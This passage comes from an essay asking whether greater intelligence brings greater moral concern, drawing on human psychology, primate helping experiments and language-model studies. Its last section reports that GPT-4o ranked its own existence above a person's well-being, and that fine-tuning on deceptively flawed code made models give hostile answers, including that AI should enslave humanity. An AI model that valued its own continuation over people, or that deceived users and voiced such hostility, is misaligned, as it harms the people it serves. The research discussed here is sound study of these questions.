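Psychologists have also asked whether people who think carefully favour the greater good, often using dilemmas like the footbridge case, where pushing a stranger in front of a trolley would save five people. Someone who says he would push the stranger may care a great deal about the five, or may not mind killing. *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct* describes a method called process dissociation, which separates these motives by adding cases where the harm does not serve the greater good.

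Suppose Anna rejects harm in 90% of the cases where it does no greater good and in 50% of the cases where it does. Ben rejects it in 50% and 10% of these cases, respectively. The difference between the two rates measures concern for outcomes, and it is 40 percentage points for both of them. In the other 60% of cases, concern for outcomes does not decide the answer. Aversion to harm is the share of those cases in which a person still rejects harm, which is 50/60, or 83%, for Anna and 10/60, or 17%, for Ben. An ordinary set of dilemmas would make Ben look more utilitarian than Anna, although they care equally about outcomes.

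Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*, used this method in two studies. They gave participants arithmetic problems that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who did well on these problems showed more concern for outcomes and no more or less aversion to harm, while those who did well on logic problems showed more of both.

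Careful thinkers did not all move towards judging actions by their total benefits. In Medical Xpress (2019), Conway explained that a person can have logical grounds for refusing to cause harm directly, such as the belief that letting people break moral rules might undermine society. That belief could rest on concern for everyone's happiness, so the result doesn't show that reflective people care less about general happiness.

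According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), some studies that forced people to answer quickly found fewer utilitarian judgements, some found more, and others found no change. *Beyond Trolleyology* warns that psychologists have tended to cite the studies that link reflection with utilitarian judgement and leave out the rest.

Most of these dilemmas also involve sacrificing somebody else, which an egoist could willingly do. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, included cases where the person answering would suffer, and concluded that reflection leads people to favour the greater good there too. This is closer to the evidence needed for a "yes", but people can say they would die for five strangers without being willing to do it.

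### Whether ethics professors behave better

Professors of ethics spend their working lives on moral arguments, so they should behave unusually well if such arguments change what people want. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethics professors at universities in five American states, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked each professor for their views on issues such as eating meat, voting and giving blood, and then asked about their own behavior.

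The largest difference of opinion was about meat:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, but only somewhat less likely to have eaten mammal meat the night before. Most professors in all three groups thought it good to give blood regularly, but 5% or fewer in each group gave it twice a year. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no issue on which ethicists behaved significantly better than both of the other groups.

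Respondents did not always report their behaviour accurately. Among those who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, when the figure should have been 14% at most. For voting, though, Schwitzgebel and Rust could check official records, and the three groups had voted at almost exactly the same rate. A bigger limitation is that the survey compared professors who study ethics with professors who don't, and all of them are probably well above average in intelligence. It therefore tests whether moral reflection improves conduct, but provides little evidence about the effect of intelligence itself.

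Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) reported that researchers later repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved much like their colleagues on most issues, but this time they reported eating less meat.

An experiment with students gives more support to the idea that moral arguments can change conduct. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned more than a thousand students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others. Random assignment makes wealth and upbringing unlikely explanations, and the students gained nothing by giving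 up meat. But many of them probably already disliked cruelty to animals, and the discussion may have shown them what followed from that concern.

### What philosophers believe

Philosophers' opinions are another way to see where reflection leads. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of about 1,800 professional philosophers, 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of views, including utilitarianism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. About 32% favoured deontology, which gives rules and duties weight of their own, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Moral realism was favoured by 62% and rejected by 26%. Asked about Nozick's experience machine, 13% said they would enter it and 77% said they would not.

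These figures count against the idea that intelligent people who reflect on ethics all become utilitarians or hedonists. They count less against the idea that such people value general happiness as one end among several, which, according to Crisp, even a deontologist could do. The questions about consequentialism and the experience machine don't show how many philosophers hold that more modest view, or how much any of them would give up for a stranger.

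### People who make large sacrifices

Studying people who do give up a great deal avoids that problem. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups: 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to decide which donations do the most good; 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger; and 176 ordinary people with similar backgrounds. The effective altruists reported giving away about 16% of their income, the organ donors about 10%, and the ordinary people under 4%.

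The effective altruists did better than the ordinary people on tests of reasoning. Sumner would expect this, but the movement recruits largely by argument, so people who enjoy arguments are more likely to join. The organ donors did worse than the ordinary people on problems like the bat and ball, though better on a set of harder ones. They stood out more for their concern for others' feelings. Among the ordinary people, empathy predicted impartial and effective generosity better than reasoning did.

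Among both effective altruists and organ donors, those with higher reasoning scores directed more money to effective charities in an experimental task. But the effective altruists who were most willing to change their minds in response to evidence tended to report giving less money and time in real life. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may sometimes make people more aware of what else they could do with their money. Intelligence may be more useful for deciding where help should go than for making people want to help.

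Children who become vegetarian in meat-eating families are a useful comparison because they are too young to have chosen a career in ethics and have little money to donate. In *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026) expected these children to be more reflective than others. They tested 385 adults, who reported their childhood diets, and 236 children aged 8 to 11. Of the 111 adults who had become vegetarian on their own as children, 92 said their main reason was the animals. These 111 averaged 2.16 correct answers on a test with four trick questions, compared with 2.29 for adults who had eaten meat as children. The groups of children did not differ significantly either.

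The adult groups did differ in how much they valued humans above other animals. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had become vegetarian on their own averaged 1.29, and those who had eaten meat as children averaged 2.19. The study measured reflection crudely, with four trick questions, and people's answers to them did not agree closely with one another. Wilks and colleagues recruited many of the adults through vegetarian groups online, and more than half of those who had eaten meat as children had since given it up. The study makes a large difference in reflection between the groups unlikely, but it could have missed a small one.

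### The moral circle in history

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more ambitious case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, which is called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. The gains were largest on questions that call for abstract thinking. Someone in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while people now say that both are mammals. Pinker thinks this kind of abstraction also helps people set aside their own position and consider someone else's. He adopts Singer's image of an escalator of reason, and points out that civil rights, women's rights and animal rights all advanced during the same century.

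Flynn gave an example of how this might work. When he asked his father to imagine waking up to find that his skin had turned black, his father replied that this had never happened to anyone. Someone who refuses to consider hypothetical cases is hard to persuade with an argument about fairness.

But incomes, schooling, travel and television also increased in those decades, and any of them could have widened people's sympathies. Studies that follow individuals are more informative. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) used records of about 7,000 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 were less racist and more supportive of working women at 30. Differences in education and social class explained only part of the link.

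This comes closer to the evidence we need than most of the experiments. But people were reporting attitudes that educated Britons already admired in 2000, and bright children may simply be quicker to learn which opinions their society respects. In the early twentieth century, many highly educated people respected eugenics, and the statistician Ronald Fisher and the economist John Maynard Keynes both supported it. We would need to know whether bright children also grow up to care about those whom educated opinion ignores.

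In *The Narrowing Circle* (2012), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people who describe the moral circle's growth overlook what has dropped out of it. Many societies thought they had serious duties to their gods and dead ancestors, and some protected sacred animals that people now kill freely. These examples weaken the claim that the circle only expands, but they matter less to the question of general happiness. Someone who stops making offerings to a god because she no longer believes in him has not stopped caring about anyone who can feel. And people who spared a sacred animal may have done so to please a god, without considering the animal's happiness.

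Factory farming is a more serious problem for Pinker's argument. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. That is roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population is only a little over two and a half times as large. If the treatment of animals shows how much people care about them, concern has shrunk during the same decades in which test scores rose.

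That inference is also too simple. People in 1900 ate less chicken because it was expensive, and many of them might have welcomed factory farms. Concern for animals could have grown while cheap meat and new machinery did more harm than the extra concern prevented. The professors who disapproved of meat and ate it anyway show how this can happen. Historical opinions and conduct are therefore both poor measures of concern, since people may not mean their opinions or act on them, and their conduct depends on what is cheap.

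### Why history seems to lead to us

McCluskey's warning about measuring the circle by present standards applies even to a society that learns nothing. Suppose a society cares about 10 of 20 kinds of creature, and each century it stops caring about one kind and starts caring about another, both chosen at random. Its circle never grows, and no argument or discovery guides the changes.

A historian in this society scores each past century by counting how many of the 10 kinds people care about today also received concern then. The present scores 10. The score is 9 for one century ago, and it averages 8.2 for two centuries ago, about 6.6 for five and about 5.5 for ten. To her, this looks like a thousand years of moral progress that speeds up toward her own time. Five centuries from now, another historian using the same method will give her generation about 6.6 and consider it morally blind.

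We can avoid this mistake by choosing the standard in advance. If the standard is how close people have come to giving moral weight to everyone who can feel, the abolition of slavery was progress regardless of what people admire now, and the growth of factory farming was probably a setback. But even a real trend could have many causes. To show that intelligence was one of them, Pinker would need to separate its effect from the effects of wealth, schooling and fashion, which historical records rarely allow.

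### From people to another species

Studies of human intelligence and moral concern cover only one species, and nearly all the people in them inherited a capacity for sympathy from ancestors who lived in groups and raised helpless children. This limitation would remain even if researchers found that more intelligent people care more about strangers after accounting for everything else.

In a simple model, a creature's concern for others equals its sympathy multiplied by its understanding of their situation. If every human has a sympathy of 1, a person with an understanding of 2 has a concern of 2, and a person with an understanding of 3 has a concern of 3. A researcher who measured only humans would find that concern rises in proportion to understanding, and might wrongly conclude that understanding alone produces concern. Darwin's worker bee has a sympathy of 0 for drones, so her concern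 for them would remain 0 however much she understood.

The human data fit both theories equally well, because sympathy hardly varies among the people sampled. Psychopaths are a partial exception. They lack sympathy, and intelligence does not seem to supply it, but even they grew up among people who feel sympathy and who taught them what others expect.

The same reasoning limits what we can learn from the studies that found no link. The difference in intelligence between two groups of Warwick students is tiny compared with the difference between humans and a species that surpasses them at every intellectual task. Some moral insight might need a mind well beyond ours. Comparing humans with each other would then not reveal its link to intelligence, just as comparing clever mice with dull ones would reveal no link between intelligence and algebra.

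## What other animals and AI systems show

Comparing animal species avoids a weakness of the human studies, in which nearly everyone had inherited much the same capacity for sympathy. It can show whether members of more intelligent species help one another more.

### Unprompted helping among primates

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, chimpanzees and children in Zurich kindergartens. They placed a bowl of food on a sliding board just out of the group's reach. Any member could bring the board closer by pulling a handle. The bowl was too far from the handle for the puller to reach, and the board slid away when the puller let go, so pulling the handle could only feed other members of the group.

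An animal might also pull because it liked pulling, or because it mistakenly expected to eat. To test the first explanation, Burkart and colleagues ran sessions with an empty bowl, and they counted an animal as helping only if it pulled significantly more often when there was food. To test the second, they put a grid in front of the bowl for the groups that kept helping, so that no animal could eat. Animals that had been pulling to feed others should then have gradually stopped.

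Burkart and colleagues compared several explanations of why some species helped more than others. They used brain size as a rough measure of intelligence. They also measured how calmly each group shared food, whether the species hunted together or formed lasting pairs, and how much its members helped mothers care for their young. Shared care of the young predicted helping best. The table shows how much worse some of the other explanations did on AICc, a statistical score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity:

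| Explanation | Gap, without humans | Gap, with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting pairs | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance at meals | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Hunting together | 23.6 | 29.4 |

Statisticians often convert a gap of *d* into relative support with the formula *e*^(*d*/2). By this measure, the data without humans support shared care about 21,000 times as strongly as they support brain size. That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because it comes from only 14 species and depends on each species' helping score being accurate.

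When brain size was considered alone, larger-brained species helped slightly less, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence made animals kinder. This weak effect was no longer significant once Burkart and colleagues accounted for shared care. Human children helped about as much as the pattern in other primates predicts for a species that shares care as much as ours, so their large brains were not needed to explain their generosity.

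These results fit Darwin's view that concern for others grew out of affection between parents and offspring. Marmosets are small monkeys whose fathers and older siblings carry and feed the infants. A helper that offers food unprompted keeps more of its relatives alive, and the same habit can then benefit other members of the group.

Burkart and colleagues suggest that shared care also helped make humans intelligent, because ancestors who wanted to help one another could teach and learn more. If so, intelligence and concern would go together in our species because concern came first. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* objects that primates that share care do not generally have larger brains. Marmosets and their relatives, for example, have unusually many offspring but rather small brains for their size. This objection challenges the explanation of human intelligence,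 but not the link between shared care and helping.

Marmosets are not impartial, though. A breeding female sometimes kills the infants of another female in her own group, much as the worker bees in Darwin's example kill their brothers. Shared care seems to produce concern for particular companions, and something more would be needed to extend that concern to everyone who can feel.

Outside the primates, the pattern is less consistent. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists azure-winged magpies as having helped in experiments and ravens, which are known for solving problems well, as not having helped. Of the two, only the magpies share the care of their young. But African grey parrots, which are also clever and raise their chicks in pairs, did help. Meerkats share care but did not help. Cotton-top tamarins, which also share care,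 did not help in one study but provided food in Burkart and colleagues' test. Shared care is therefore not the whole explanation, and some of the differences between species may come from differences between experiments.

### Whether chimpanzees care about their companions

Findings about chimpanzees' generosity can depend a lot on the experiment. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals, and mothers raise their young with little help. In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) let 18 chimpanzees choose between delivering food to both themselves and a familiar chimpanzee in the next enclosure, or only to themselves. The chooser received the same food either way, so it gave up nothing by being generous.

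In some trials the next enclosure was empty, which showed how often a chimpanzee would pick the generous option when no partner could benefit. At a centre in Louisiana, the chimpanzees picked it 56% of the time when they were alone and 58% when they had a partner. At another in Texas, they picked it 48% of the time in both cases. None of the 18 chimpanzees was significantly more generous when a partner was present, and the position of the food affected their choices more than the presence of a partner did.

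Silk and colleagues thought the chimpanzees probably realised that they were feeding others, because their partners sometimes begged and the Louisiana chimpanzees had all been recipients themselves. They suggested testing species that raise their young cooperatively, as Burkart and colleagues later did.

Horner, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different method. Seven female chimpanzees chose between two kinds of token. One could be exchanged for food for both the chooser and her partner, and the other for food for the chooser only. Each female worked with three partners, and the group as a whole chose the generous token significantly more often. Pressure from a partner made the chooser less generous, so she was not simply giving in.

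The psychologist Michael Tomasello told The New York Times (2011) that the results were impossible to interpret because Horner and colleagues ran the control sessions after the main ones. By then, he said, the chimpanzees might just have been tired of choosing the generous token. He accepted that chimpanzees help others when they lose little by it, but not that they give up food for others. He had co-authored Warneken, Hare and colleagues' *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), in which chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human without any reward and helped an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

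An experiment's design can make animals appear to be helping. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) tested two groups in which the same action had opposite effects: in one it released a box of food to a partner, and in the other it kept food from the partner. The chimpanzees performed the action regardless of its effect, so they would have looked kind if the experiment had included only the first group.

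A larger study gives more reason to think that chimpanzees sometimes act for others. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) installed a button that released juice from a distant fountain at a Zambian sanctuary. The chimpanzee pressing the button could not reach the juice. The 29 chimpanzees who used the button at least three times pressed it more often when others could drink than when the juice flowed where none could reach it. After about a third of the presses, however, the chimpanzee who had pressed the button went towards the fountain, apparently hoping for juice. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate such motives from concern for others.

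The three groups at the sanctuary also differed considerably in generosity, and the most generous one came from a community that fed together peacefully. All three groups were chimpanzees, so differences in intelligence are unlikely to explain this. The result also raises a doubt about Burkart and colleagues' comparison, which included only one group for 11 of the 15 species, because a different group of chimpanzees might have scored higher.

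The evidence suggests that chimpanzees help in some circumstances, but not that their intelligence makes them more generous than marmosets. It counts against the idea that concern grows steadily with intelligence. It has much less bearing on Singer's escalator, which starts only once creatures can ask one another for reasons. Humans are the only species known to do this, and we also share the care of our children, so we cannot learn from comparing primates what reasoning would have done without the feelings that shared care gave us.

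### What language models appear to value

Abilities and motives evolve together in animals, and no experimenter can give a marmoset a chimpanzee's intelligence while leaving its feelings unchanged. AI systems come closer to allowing such an experiment. Developers can build larger and smaller models in much the same way, or retrain one model to respond differently while it keeps most of its skills. The main studies examine language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Companies then train them further to be helpful and polite.

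In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models of varying ability to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a certain number of lives. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and several sizes of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. From thousands of these choices, the researchers worked out scores that predicted which outcome each model would pick. They presented each pair in both orders, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

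More capable models gave more consistent answers. If they chose A over B and B over C, they were more likely to choose A over C. But the honeycomb bees could be just as consistent without caring about anyone else.

GPT-4o's choices were not impartial. Mazeika and colleagues compared lives in different countries by finding the numbers at which two outcomes received the same score, and saving one person in Japan scored about as high as saving ten in the United States. GPT-4o's own existence also ranked above the well-being of a middle-class American. If these answers reflect what the model values, a considerable increase in ability had not led it to care equally about everyone.

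It is unclear whether they do reflect that. Mazeika and colleagues' questions forced a choice, and when people ask such models directly whether all lives matter equally, the models usually say yes. Someone who held that view could answer the forced questions at random, so consistently favouring one country still needs an explanation. But the explanation might be an association between words that wouldn't affect what the model did in any other situation. Ethics professors' opinions about eating meat were a poor guide to whether they ate it, and a language model's answers to a questionnaire may be a worse guide to its behaviour.

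The more capable models also agreed more with one another. All the models had learned from much of the same writing, and companies had trained them to behave in similar ways. Sumner might take the agreement as a sign that intelligent minds converge on the same values, but it could also arise because more capable models learn the same material better.

### Changing a model's values without making it less intelligent

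In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) changed a model's apparent values with a small amount of further training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with a hidden security flaw. None of the examples mentioned ethics or the treatment of people. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

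The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, and some of those answers said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. In a comparison experiment, the training code had the same flaws, but the user had asked for them, for instance to teach a class on computer security. That training did not have the same broad effect, so flawed code was not enough to cause it. Apparently it also mattered that the examples in the first experiment showed someone deceiving the person who had asked for help.

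The retrained model could still write programs and hold a conversation, but a few thousand examples on another subject had damaged its apparent concern for people. Betley and colleagues published a further version of the study in *Nature* in 2026, in which the rate of such answers reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model. A version of Qwen also showed the effect, while the smaller GPT-4o mini hardly showed it on the same questions. The comparison covers only a few models, which differed in more than ability, but it gives no sign that good values are harder to train out of more intelligent models.

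The experiment also shows how much these systems depend on human writing. In that writing, people who cheat their clients are often callous in other ways. A model learns this pattern, so training it to behave badly in one way may lead it to imitate someone who behaves badly in general. An alien species would have no reason to group vices in the same way.

Kindness in a language model is weak evidence about intelligence for the same reason. Citing research from 2025 and 2026, Myers and Everett accept in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that the more capable of today's widely used models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. But they attribute this mainly to companies' safety training, and say that equally capable models without it do not show the same agreement. Even before safety training, a model has been trained on many stories, sermons and arguments about how to treat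 others.

To find out what intelligence contributes, researchers would need to build a series of increasingly capable systems that had not learned from human moral writing or been trained to behave well. If the more capable systems came to protect creatures that could do nothing for them, that would strongly support Sumner's view. Neither Mazeika's nor Betley's experiments come close to this, and their results may not apply to the much more capable models that companies have released since.

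The studies give somewhat better evidence for the orthogonality thesis, which needs only examples of ability without concern for others. The retrained GPT-4o looks like such an example, but its hostile answers may have been a kind of role-play rather than evidence of a final end, and it was far less intelligent than the species in question.

### Why people expect intelligent machines to be kind

The optimistic view may seem natural for reasons that have little to do with this evidence. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mainly in Britain, and recorded their plans in advance. In most of the studies, participants judged the character of a man called Tom or an imaginary AI called OmegaAI after reading a description. Those told that Tom or OmegaAI was highly intelligent expected more moral behaviour than those told that the intelligence was low.

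This could have been a reasonable inference about knowledge, since a more intelligent machine would probably understand moral rules better. Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence for some participants as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also asked separately about OmegaAI's moral competence, such as whether it could predict the harm it might do, and its moral motivation, such as whether it wanted to help others and avoid harming them.

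In a study by Myers and Everett, participants rated an unintelligent character, either a man named Tom or a machine named OmegaAI, and rated the character again after a scientific breakthrough had greatly increased its intelligence. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI, although the story included no sign that either had started to care about anyone. When Myers and Everett asked another group directly what such a breakthrough would change, people again expected both competence and motivation to increase.

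In several of the studies, participants expected greater intelligence to make an AI more dangerous as well as more trustworthy, so they were not simply assuming that everything about a clever machine is good. People also made the reverse inference, expecting Tom or OmegaAI to be more intelligent after becoming more moral. If people tend to see kindness as a sign of intelligence, a brilliant species that ignored suffering might seem less intelligent to them.

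These results help explain why many people find it hard to believe that a mind could surpass ours in everything except concern for others, but they do not show that such people are wrong. Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. The participants may have been drawing on experience of human beings, in whom the two traits might be connected to some extent. Singer and Sumner also give reasons for their views, and showing that other people reach a similar conclusion without those reasons does not answer them.

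But the participants' confidence adds no support either. They may have been generalising from the people they know, whose ancestors depended on one another to bring up their children. Myers and Everett propose that later studies ask about animals and imaginary aliens. One such study could ask whether people would expect the same of a highly intelligent species whose young hatch alone and never meet their parents.
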